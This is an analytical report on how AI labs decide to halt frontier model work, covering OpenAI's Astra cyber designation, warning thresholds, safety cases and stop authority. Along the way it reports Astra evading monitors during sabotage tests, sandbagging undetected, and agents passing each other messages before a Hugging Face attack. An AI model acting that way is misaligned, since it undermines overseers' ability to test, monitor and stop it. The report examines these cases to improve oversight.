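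OpenAI's explanation is that Astra's safeguards were good enough. It said a model this capable needs protection against misuse by people and against harmful actions the model takes on its own. To deal with misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of these tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and other filters were supposed to catch some of what got through. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. To prevent harmful actions by the model itself, it relied on alignment training and on monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes further controls on development, including encrypted checkpoints and alignment tests that could block internal use.

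On this account, OpenAI already had the necessary protections when it made the designation, so there was nothing left to halt. That reading is defensible for 1 September but harder to defend for August, because the framework also requires additional safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and by 7 August the company thought that Astra might already have done so. Axios described the framework as requiring OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, but the clause uses the word "halt". OpenAI could answer that "cannot rule out" is different from reaching the threshold, and that the work it allowed met the stricter rules. Even so, it has not described any point when all development of Astra stopped, and it restarted its largest RL run, for future versions of Astra, four days before the formal designation.

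The promised update also doesn't appear to have come first. OpenAI's September announcements apply the 2025 test and don't mention a new version of the framework. OpenAI used the same post to set out what Astra's safeguards had to achieve and to declare that Astra had them. The safeguards may be excellent, but nobody outside the company could compare them with a standard fixed earlier.

Critics had complained about this part of the framework long before Astra. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, called the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but "underspecified". It objected that the sections on safeguards generally left out how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The Astra case largely supports this criticism. The designation process did cause delays, but OpenAI could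 decide what "sufficiently" meant while it was preparing the launch.

### Leaving room between tests

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber ability in February 2026, only about six months before the Astra warning. After the warning, many Astra jobs had to wait while engineers moved them to more secure systems. A lab can shorten that wait by setting a warning level below the halt level and starting the engineering work when a model reaches it.

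Suppose a lab will halt development if a model completes 40% of a set of difficult hacking tasks. Scores on these tasks have been doubling every four months, and the lab tests every two months. Between tests, scores can grow by a factor of 2^(2/4), or about 1.41. Dividing 40% by 1.41 gives a warning level of about 28%.

If a model scores 27%, the lab can expect about 38% at the next test, which is still below the 40% halt level. A model that scores 39% doesn't trigger a halt either, but at this rate it will pass 40% within five days and reach 55% before anyone tests it again.

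The lab also needs time to act on what it finds. In general:

warning level = halt level ÷ 2^((time between tests + time needed to act) ÷ doubling time)

| Time between tests | Warning level if the lab can act at once | Warning level if it needs a month to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 34% | 28% |
| 2 months | 28% | 24% |
| 4 months | 20% | 17% |

Testing more often lets the lab set a higher warning level, which reduces false alarms. But these numbers assume that the past trend continues. If a new training method halves the doubling time to two months, the lab that tests every two months should have set its warning at 20%, even if it can act at once. Scores also vary by chance, so on a test of 100 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 28% will quite often score as low as 24% or as high as 32%.

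A low score may also reflect poor testing. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to prompt models and connect them to tools. A model can therefore reach the level that triggers a halt after training ends.

All of these are reasons to set the warning low, which a lab can reasonably do if the warning only starts preparations. The lab might, for example, begin testing every two weeks and build the secure environment it would need at 40%. OpenAI's framework takes a similar approach without the numbers, committing the company to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold.

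### What a score can miss

Some tests are inconclusive. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much further the model could go, and OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI also used expert-led assessments, in which Astra combined previously unknown flaws to break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer it was running on. These results, not the perfect score alone, led to the Critical designation, 25 days after OpenAI first said it could not rule out that level.

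OpenAI tightened security without waiting for that answer. A lab could make this a standing rule and treat an inconclusive test as a crossed threshold until a better test is ready. Otherwise a team under pressure has a reason to keep its tests inconclusive.

Models can also fail tests deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's framework offers the options of finding a testing method that overcomes the sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's true ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can underperform deliberately without its monitors noticing. The finding comes from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra sandbags of its own accord.

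This hardly matters for Astra's cyber rating, because sandbagging could only have hidden more ability and the rating was already Critical. It matters more where a low score keeps a threshold from applying, as it might for self-improvement. Tests of behaviour have the same problem. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. It advised readers to consider the results alongside evidence that the model can tell when it is being tested.

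Finally, a lab may need to stop because of something nobody listed. No capability score set off the halt after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had foreseen part of the danger, warning in its 2025 framework that a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But it treated this as an ability to test for and protect against, and its capability thresholds gave staff no particular reason to halt a run when agents started leaving each other messages.

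As well as triggers for abilities, labs can add triggers for events, such as unauthorised internet access, an attempt to disable a monitor, or communication between agents that are supposed to be separate. OpenAI's alert rule covers some of these. Any list will be incomplete, though, and Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies committed to a process for identifying new kinds of risk. To help cover the gaps, a lab could add a catch-all trigger that pauses a run if its team can't explain some behaviour within a set time. Models constantly do odd things, so this trigger would cause many false alarms unless the lab limited it to behaviour that involves access to other systems or attempts to avoid oversight.

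A lab may also need a minimum standard of behaviour, whatever a model's abilities. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI evidently had a standard and acted on it, but outsiders can't tell from that phrase how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI will apply the same standard next time.

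### Requiring evidence of safety

Under a fixed threshold, work continues if the lab fails to list a risk or run a test. A stricter rule allows development to proceed only if the lab has shown that it is acceptably safe, so missing evidence leads to a halt.

The lab would show this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that such cases typically rely on: that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it, or that the model is unlikely to try.

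For a model like Astra, none of these is easy to make. OpenAI has said that Astra has the dangerous ability. Its safeguards include monitors, but in some tests Astra evaded them when instructed to carry out sabotage. The evidence that Astra is unlikely to try is encouraging, though OpenAI has warned about the limits of what such tests can establish. A strict reviewer might have delayed the release for months. Someone who fears a repeat of the Hugging Face attack will think the rule is meant to cause such delays. OpenAI would point out that Astra can also help defenders find and repair flaws, and that they would go without that help during the delay.

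Arguments for safety also depend on who judges them. In August, Anthropic argued that following the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause unnecessary, Axios reported, but it soon disclosed a narrower pause of its own. A company can write a long and sincere argument for what it already wanted to do. A fixed threshold, such as 40%, is cruder but harder to argue around, because anyone can see whether a result exceeds it.

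A lab could combine the two approaches. Below the warning level, work would continue unless a test or an incident triggered a halt. Above it, each further stage would need an approved safety case, and the lab would pause if a question remained unresolved. OpenAI's 30-minute rule already puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, but a wrong decision under that rule may waste only an evening's work. The same default would be much harder to accept for a large training run, where the unresolved question could take months to answer.

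## Deciding who may order a stop

Suppose OpenAI's alert system pages the safety, security and research teams. After 30 minutes the deadline has passed, and the security team wants to pause the run, but the research team insists it has explained the alarm. The teams still need someone with the authority to decide whether to pause the run.

*Stop authority* is the recognised power to halt specified work without first getting someone else's consent. Many people at a lab have less power than this. A reviewer can advise against a launch and be overruled, and the on-call engineer in the Friday-night example had only the computer permissions to kill the job.

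### Six possible holders

| Holder | Speed | Knowledge | Independence | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any technical employee | Minutes | Often sees the evidence first, but may lack context | Low, since managers control pay and promotion | Mistakes, grudges and sabotage |
| On-call officer | Minutes, at any hour | Knows the systems, but relies on the caller for evidence | Low to moderate | Small, because everyone knows who is on duty |
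| Safety committee | Hours or days | Broad expertise | Depends on who appoints it | Delay without a decision |
| Chief executive | Minutes, once reached | A wide view, mostly second-hand | Low, since the launch is also the chief executive's job | Refusing a halt, or ending one early |
| Board | Days, unless it prepares | Mostly what managers report | Higher, if directors have no stake in the launch | Using a halt in some other dispute |
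| Outside body | Hours to months | Usually the least | Highest from the company, though it has its own interests | Political or clumsy orders |

The people who see a danger first are usually too junior to resist a manager, and anyone senior enough to do so hears about it late.

The fastest arrangement is to let every technical employee order a halt, as Toyota does with the cord on its production lines. But people often fail to use a power that everyone shares. Perez describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator near Boston in February 2026, was caught in the steps, and died ten days later. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button, although anyone was allowed to. An on-call officer makes such inaction less likely, because one named person has a duty to act.

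A committee can weigh conflicting evidence, but its members need time to read it and meet. Staff will probably obey the chief executive, who can act at once but has usually promised the release to customers and investors.

Outside bodies can also force a stop quickly. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company had 90 minutes to take one of them down, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. Anthropic finished restoring access on 1 July, after training a filter against the bypass that had worried officials. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, under protest. Perez finds that no federal law specifies who may halt an AI system, and an executive order signed a week before the Anthropic order expressly did not authorise compulsory approval of new models.

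OpenAI has since let in outside evaluators too, but the terms Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cover access and publication, not stopping work.

Staff need more than authority to stop a system. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and the models labelled about 80% of them as having no stop. Where someone could have stopped a system but nobody did, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for agents. A lab may therefore give its staff the right to halt an agent but not the technical means to do it.

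### A short halt for anyone, a long one for the board

Since no holder does well on all four measures, a lab can let different holders order halts of different lengths. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out such a design for a scenario in which the US government has brought AGI development into a single project under its control. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on interviews with experts and takes no position on whether the government should do this.

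In her design, any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent risk can halt a training run. One point of contact carries out the order without needing anyone else's permission. Senior staff take turns in this role and do not interact with the model while on duty, in case it has become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping it.

Longer halts need more senior approval. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a written justification within the hour and a report to the board within "several more" hours. The timeline below applies her scheme to the researcher who found the odd logs at ten on a Friday night, taking "several" to mean four.

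| Hours since the call | Clock | What happens | Who can keep the run halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Friday, 10 pm | The researcher asks for a halt, and the contact carries it out | The researcher |
| 1 | 11 pm | She has sent a written justification to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams | Senior staff |
| 5 | Saturday, 3 am | If those teams find the threat credible, the case reaches the board and a designated government official | Senior staff, until the board decides |
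| After 5 | Saturday onwards | The board extends the halt or lets training resume | The board |

The run has already stopped by the time the vice-president hears about the matter. Anyone who wants to restart it has to argue with people whose job is to assess the risk.

An employee who opposes the project, or secretly works for a rival, could sabotage it by repeatedly halting it in the name of safety. Hastings-Woodhouse answers that requiring senior approval after the first hour limits the damage. She also considers a weaker version, in which staff may only request a pause and the compliance or risk-monitoring team must answer quickly.

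The choice between the two depends on how fast a model could do irreversible harm. Some researchers think an AI system might improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes, which Hastings-Woodhouse calls speculative but not ruled out. If that is possible, a review could take too long. The Hugging Face attack was slower. Nobody requested a stop, but a one-hour review would have been quick enough, because OpenAI's agents had set up their second message board three days before the break-in.

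An insider who wants to do damage also has better methods than ordering a halt, which draws attention to the person who ordered it. Corrupting the training data or quietly copying the model would be harder to notice. Repeated false alarms are a more realistic problem. If someone has recently ordered several halts without good reason, a lab could require a second person to sign any further halt they order, provided that somebody other than their manager imposes this rule.

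Hastings-Woodhouse wants the technical team to present a safety case to the board before training resumes, and she suggests that resuming might require a supermajority vote. If this applied to every halt, one employee could stop a run for an hour and only the board could restart it, so her answer to sabotage would fail. The sensible reading is that senior staff can end a short halt once they have explained the alarm, and that the stricter procedure applies to longer halts.

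### Moving the design into a company

Hastings-Woodhouse's board would consist of technical experts, and an act of Congress would give it binding authority. Company directors get their power from the company's charter and from whoever elects them, and they get most of their information from the managers whose work they might stop. They also have other jobs, so a company that wanted a board decision overnight would need a few directors on call, with their own technical advisers.

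In the government project, the President could order an immediate halt, but the final decision to resume would belong to the board. A company could copy this by letting its chief executive stop any work without anyone else's approval, but requiring the board's consent to restart it after a long halt. OpenAI's published rules give the chief executive the final decision on both stopping and restarting, unless the board steps in.

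Competition also matters more when a halt is longer. A company can probably stop for an hour without falling far behind its rivals, but they will come up in every discussion of a month-long halt. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single national project could set one standard for pausing without the risk that a less careful company would overtake it.

Her emergency procedure covers training runs, but a company also has customers using its products. Cutting off a hospital's software for an hour could itself cause harm. A company could reasonably let any technical employee halt a training run or a test, but leave decisions about stopping products in use to an on-call officer who knows what depends on them.

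A company's task is easier in one respect, because it can use a remote switch. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's data centres cut off from outside networks, which rules out such a switch and means someone must be on site. OpenAI's new stopping system, Control Room, works across its research computers. *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, published by CIOL, reports that a researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop through it. If researchers can use it to stop other teams' jobs, the researcher on Friday night could have stopped the run herself. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not disclosed how often staff have used the system or how many false alarms have led to a halt.

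### What an hour's halt is worth

Whether it is reasonable to give junior staff this power depends partly on what their mistakes would cost. Suppose that halting a large run for an hour costs $500,000 in idle computers and lost time, and that the danger, if real, would cause $1 billion of harm. The halt is worth making if the chance of harm is above a break-even level:

break-even chance = cost of the halt ÷ harm it would avert

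If each halt costs $500,000 and a necessary one averts $1 billion of harm, the lab breaks even when one alarm in 2,000 (0.05%) is real. At that rate, it would spend $1 billion on 2,000 halts, 1,999 of them unnecessary, and avert $1 billion of harm with the other one. If a larger share of alarms is real, the harm averted exceeds the cost of the halts.

The same sum supports asking for better evidence as a halt gets longer:

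| Length of halt | Cost | Break-even chance | True alarms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $500,000 | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 5 hours | $2.5 million | 0.25% | 1 in 400 |
| 1 day | $12 million | 1.2% | About 1 in 83 |
| 1 week | $84 million | 8.4% | About 1 in 12 |

An odd log and a researcher's bad feeling might well be enough to justify pausing a project for an hour. Few people would halt it for a week on that evidence, and the lab should have learned more before a pause lasts that long.

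The break-even calculation is hard to apply because nobody can look at a strange log and tell a 0.03% chance of disaster from a 0.3% chance. A lab would need a long record of alarms to estimate the rate. The calculation also assumes that a halt averts all the harm. If halts work only half the time, the break-even chance doubles to 0.1%, or one in 1,000. It also leaves out the harm a halt can cause, for example by interrupting an agent halfway through a change to a live system.

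The costs and benefits also fall on different people. If the company expected to pay only $100 million of the $1 billion, through lawsuits and lost business, its own break-even chance would be 0.5%. It would then ignore many alarms that the public would want it to act on.

False alarms also wear people down, which the dollar figures don't capture. Two thousand one-hour halts add up to 83 days without training, and staff would stop taking the alarms seriously long before the last one. Finally, the method gives little guidance when the possible harm is enormous. For a $100 billion catastrophe, the break-even chance is one in 200,000, so almost any oddity in a log could justify stopping. A lab would still need triggers written in advance to decide which oddities should lead to a halt.

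### The OpenAI board in November 2023

The best-known test of a board's power at an AI lab came on 17 November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the company, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The decision did not concern a training run. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with the directors and gave few details.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but turned out to have little practical power. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Within five days the board agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, including Helen Toner, gave up their seats. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the company's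 later effort to restructure itself to this episode.

A board may still be able to stop a lab's work. OpenAI's directors had not ordered a halt to anything when they dismissed the chief executive, and OpenAI says an outside law firm later found that concerns about safety or the pace of development did not cause the dismissal. Employees might accept a two-week pause far more readily than the loss of a chief executive they liked, especially if the board could show them the evidence for pausing.

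Still, a chief executive who opposed a pause could turn the dispute into one about his leadership, and the board would then face the same contest. The 2023 board had the votes but no explanation that satisfied the staff, who could work elsewhere. A board that expects to order a halt one day needs senior researchers who have agreed beforehand that it has the authority to do so.

### OpenAI's committees after the restructuring

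In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object, on conditions that made the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee more important. Altman had left the committee in 2024.

According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even if a model is below the company's own risk thresholds, so it doesn't have to prove that the model has crossed one. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

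These terms are clear about releases but less clear about training. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and includes model development in the committee's remit. The committee could therefore argue that it may halt a training run, but neither state's document explicitly grants that power. A power over releases would not have helped with the Hugging Face agents, which did their damage during testing.

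The committee is also only partly independent. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and must receive any safety information that its directors get. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports former OpenAI employee Page Hedley's objection that the nonprofit's right to dismiss the company's directors meant little because, apart from Kolter, the two boards had the same members, who would have had to dismiss themselves. By that count, the committee's other three members were also company directors. OpenAI agreed that within a year a second director would sit only on the nonprofit's board.

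The nonprofit's board can change the committee's powers. Under the California agreement, it must notify the attorney general in advance of any material change, but the clause does not require the attorney general's consent. Disputes about the agreement go to a court in San Francisco.

Opinions of the result differ. Not for Private Gain, which had campaigned against the plan, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the result was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal, partly because of the power to halt a release. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the company (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The closest counterexample is the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned as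 chief executive within days, which somewhat supports Weissman's view.

The committee also hasn't shown publicly that it can stop a launch. In The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter says it can request delays until the company meets certain conditions. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. When OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, the company's head of safety systems explained the decision without crediting the committee. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) doesn't credit it either, and attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers.

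OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards, but it has no power to stop anything. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes every final decision. The group cannot "filibuster", meaning that leaders may go ahead without waiting for its advice. The board may reverse the leaders' decisions. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* notes that the 2025 framework did not name the group's members. Without names, outsiders can't judge how independent the members are.

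These rules applied at least until May 2026, when OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still referred to them. OpenAI then dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) used looser wording, under which safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and the board's committee oversees them. The new arrangement may work just as well, but the change shows that management can rearrange much of this structure.

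OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that no frontier RL run should continue without structured safety documentation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that several senior people would review this documentation, including a head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that any one of them could veto the run. If staff failed to acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

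OpenAI said it had begun to put these proposals into practice. Giving each reviewer a veto is better than only asking for advice, because one doubtful reviewer can stop a run. But every reviewer on that list works under the chief executive. If he can overrule or replace a reviewer who says no, the veto works only when he chooses not to do so.

### Anthropic's officer and trust

Anthropic gives part of the decision to one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2.2 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer approved training and release decisions after reviewing a model's abilities and safeguards. The chief executive and the officer made the final decision together, then informed the board. On paper, the officer's role is stronger than that of OpenAI's advisory group, because the officer could withhold approval.

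The weakness of this arrangement is the officer's lack of independence. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, so he understood the models as well as anyone but also had strong reasons to want them finished. The officer's power also depends on the policy he enforces. In February 2026, version 3 of the policy dropped the pledge to pause, which had been the clearest ground for an officer to insist on a pause.

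The Long-Term Benefit Trust works more slowly, through its choice of directors. Anthropic created it in 2023 as a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, and gave it the right to elect a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. The trust cannot halt a training run or a release itself, but it can elect directors who would be willing to. It elected its first director, Jay Kreps, in 2024 and has elected others since. A sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

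Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the officer or a director chosen by the trust ordered any of the company's halts, or a more recent delay. The Greek technology site InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), reports Anthropic's statement that it had put off pretraining new frontier models by six weeks for reasons unrelated to any safety incident. If that is true, the delay is one of the few known cases of a lab holding back a major project before something went wrong, so it would be useful to know whose idea it was.

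### Powers on paper and in use

| Body | What it can halt | Who can overrule it | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Decisions by the company's leaders, which it can reverse | Nobody inside OpenAI, though staff and investors defeated it in 2023 | Dismissed the chief executive in 2023; no known halt to work |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Releases; arguably training | The nonprofit's board, by changing its powers | Not disclosed |
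| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Nothing; it recommends | The chief executive or his delegate | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Training and releases, by withholding approval (version 2.2) | The board, by changing the policy | None publicly known |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nothing directly; it elects directors | A large majority of shareholders | Has elected directors; no known halt |
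| US government | Access to released models, through export controls | The courts | June 2026, against Anthropic |

Only the last row has a publicly confirmed halt. The other bodies may have used their powers in private, or managers may have stopped work early enough that these bodies didn't need to. Perhaps no committee has yet said no to a chief executive who wanted to continue. Until one does, its members and the staff who would have to carry out the order can't be sure what would happen.

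## Making it safe and normal for staff to call for a stop

A junior employee can be as unsure as a committee about a power that nobody has used. Suppose the company in the Friday-night example has adopted Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme, so the researcher may halt the run for an hour on her own judgement. She still has to halt another team's run at ten at night. People in other settings with a similar power often didn't use it.

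Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that in the escalator accident near Boston, about 12 people walked past the trapped man before someone called the emergency number, after roughly 18 minutes. Perez cites press coverage that two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. They were evidently willing to help, but they didn't use the stop button.

The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders that they could stop an escalator. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped a second person, and this time someone stopped it within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) says the rider just ahead hit the button. The campaign may have worked, but people could have learned the same thing from news of the death, and two accidents are too few to tell.

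Publicizing a stop button also tells pranksters about it. Perez describes how Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its stop buttons for this reason, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. A lab that worries about false alarms could make the same mistake by telling employees about the power to halt a run only once, during their first week.

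### How often workers stop unsafe work

*Stop-work authority* is the right of any worker to halt unsafe work, whoever is doing it. It is common in construction and in oil and gas. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, the US regulator for offshore drilling, made it compulsory in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013). The rule (reproduced by FindLaw) gives all personnel "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal" to stop work that creates an imminent danger.

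In 2010 the RAD Group, a training consultancy, ran an anonymous online survey asking more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries what they did when they saw something unsafe. Two-thirds worked in oil and gas services. EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* (2011) reports that 97% said their company allowed them to stop unsafe work, but they stepped in only 39% of the time. Ragain, Ragain and colleagues (2011), writing about the same survey for the drilling industry, add that speaking up stopped the behaviour immediately in 79% of cases. Together, these figures mean that workers stopped only about a third of the unsafe acts they saw.

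The survey also asked people why they usually stayed silent. About a quarter said the other person would become defensive or angry, and about a fifth said speaking up would make no difference. Both groups had some grounds for this. Respondents said that people reacted defensively to 27% of interventions and angrily to 16%, and that the unsafe behaviour later returned about half the time. Yet they overwhelmingly said they would welcome a warning from a colleague.

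People may exaggerate how often they speak up, so the true rate could be lower than 39%. The RAD Group also concluded that workers need training in how to intervene, which is the kind of service it sells. It reported that respondents did not blame their supervisors, but the two most common reasons account for less than half of the answers, and the survey did not reach people who had lost their jobs after complaining. One of the firm's own directors later gave a different account in Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, saying that workers feared punishment or being ostracised.

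*A qualitative investigation of Hispanic construction worker perspectives* shows fear much more clearly. Workers told the researchers that they could lose their job, or the next one, for complaining about a ladder, because others were waiting to replace them. One had worked for three days with an injured hand after his supervisor threatened to lay him off.

### Why an AI researcher might say nothing

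AI researchers can usually find another job, so few of them face that sort of threat. But the researcher on Friday night has other reasons to keep quiet. She is reading another team's logs and may have misunderstood them. The vice-president knows more about the release than she does and doesn't sound alarmed. If she is wrong, the team's lead may not want her on his next project. If her visa depends on her employer, she may be especially reluctant to annoy anyone. She also likes the team and knows a halt would ruin their weekend.

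She may also assume that stopping the run is someone else's job, because the company has a safety team, an on-call engineer and automated monitors, all with access to the same logs. Psychologists call people's lower likelihood of acting when others who could act are present the *bystander effect*. The effect isn't universal. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage from several countries in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts.

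The benefit of having more people watch can disappear if each assumes that another will report a problem. Suppose three employees see the same odd log, and each independently has a 39% chance of raising it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.61³, or about 77%. If that assumption lowers each person's chance to 15%, the chance that anyone raises it is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%, the same as for a single witness at the original rate. The 15% is invented, but the example shows why a lab shouldn't treat a large number of people reading the logs as a safeguard unless one of them has a duty to act.

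*We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) found that whether workers stop a job depends on their circumstances as well as their willingness. Participants in the focus groups mentioned job security, credibility and disagreement about the risk. A written policy helped, because workers could point to it as their reason for stopping. At a lab, a researcher could tell an annoyed colleague that the policy required the halt, which is easier than telling him that she distrusts his run.

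### Stopping as part of the job

The most hopeful study is Havinga, Bancroft and Rae's *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (2021), which reports on three months of fieldwork at a water company. During that time, one of the researchers rode along with six crews who repaired leaks and burst pipes. The crews often stopped work with little fuss, usually by handing the job to another crew. A lone plumber, for example, might leave a deep pipe to a pair with an excavator. The crews saw this as finding the best way to repair the pipe rather than as a decision about safety.

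Safety procedures made the crews think about stopping but rarely led them to stop. If a crew could not comply with a procedure at a site, the next crew would probably face the same problem, so handing over the job seemed pointless. Havinga and colleagues suggest that companies should give workers other ways to finish a job, ones the workers can arrange themselves.

A lab could do this by keeping a secure, isolated environment ready and letting any engineer move a suspicious run into it without asking. Telling a team that its run is continuing somewhere safer is much easier than telling it that the run is over. This won't always be possible, because a large run may take days to move, as OpenAI found with its Astra work in August 2026. Handing work over can also pass on a danger without reducing it. Ten operators at one water company are also a small sample.

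Toyota's *andon cord* makes it routine to call for a stop. A worker on the assembly line who notices a problem, such as a bolt that won't tighten, pulls a cord or presses a button. This lights a sign and calls a team leader, who comes at once. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work area, and that section halts only if they haven't solved the problem by then. A pull is therefore mainly a request for help, and most pulls cost the company very little.

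*Toyota Kata*, Mike Rother's book on Toyota's management methods, describes a plant where workers usually pulled the cord about 1,000 times a shift, or once every half-minute. When the number fell to 700, the plant's president called a meeting because he suspected that staff were leaving problems unreported. This is an anecdote about one plant, but it suggests that a fall in alarms can be a reason for concern, whereas most managers at a lab would probably be pleased by a 30% drop.

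Toyota's cord works partly because someone always answers it. A leader with time to respond is within walking distance of every worker. A lab that lets anyone raise an alarm, but has one tired on-call engineer to check them all, lacks this part of Toyota's system.

### Training junior staff to challenge their superiors

In December 1978, a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, while he worked on a problem with the landing gear. His crew mentioned the fuel several times but did not insist that he land. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Accidents like this led airlines to develop *crew resource management*, which trains junior crew to challenge a captain and trains captains to listen.

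The evidence for this training is weaker than its reputation suggests. According to Havinga and colleagues, some programmes made people more willing to challenge their superiors in training exercises, but research has not found that crew resource management as a whole improves safety. This may be partly because airline accidents are too rare for a modest improvement to show up, but Havinga and colleagues conclude that teaching people to be assertive isn't enough.

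Whether a junior employee speaks up also depends on the person listening, so the lab's vice-president needs training at least as much as the researcher does. He could learn to ask what she has seen and how to check it before asking how sure she is. Ron Ragain of the RAD Group, quoted by EHS Daily Advisor, suggests answering any intervention with "Thank you for watching my back". It sounds a little forced, but a set phrase gives a busy manager something to say before he gets defensive.

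### Where the comparison with AI fails

In most of these settings, people can quickly agree on whether the danger is real.

| Setting | What someone notices | How others can confirm it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | A person caught in the steps | By looking | A sudden halt, which can injure riders |
| Car assembly | A loose bolt | By looking, usually within a minute | Often nothing, sometimes minutes of output |
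| Drilling site | A colleague working unsafely | By checking the safety rules | An interrupted job and perhaps an argument |
| Cockpit | Low fuel or an approach that is too fast | On the instruments | A delay and extra fuel |
| RL run | Strange text in a log | Perhaps only after days of analysis | Idle chips, and a later release if the halt is long |

A problem in an AI project can be harder to confirm than a loose bolt at Toyota, which a team leader can see once a worker points to it. Two experienced researchers can read the same log and honestly disagree about whether the model was trying to escape or just looking for a file. The model may also have written something misleading, or taken the worrying action where nobody was recording. Sometimes no single step would justify a halt, as in one of Perez's scenarios, where an ordinary AI assistant drifts beyond its assigned task one reasonable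 step at a time.

The person who raised the alarm may also never learn whether she was right. A worker who reports a loose bolt can check that it was loose, but once a lab has halted a run and changed it, no one can observe what the original run would have done. Over several years, a researcher could call for three pauses, prevent one disaster and still be known for being wrong three times.

For these reasons, people at a lab are probably even more likely to stay silent than the 39% figure suggests, at least about subtle signs. For obvious events, such as a model contacting an outside server without permission, the older industries are a better guide. This is another reason for the triggers agreed in advance, which turn some disputed signs into obvious events.

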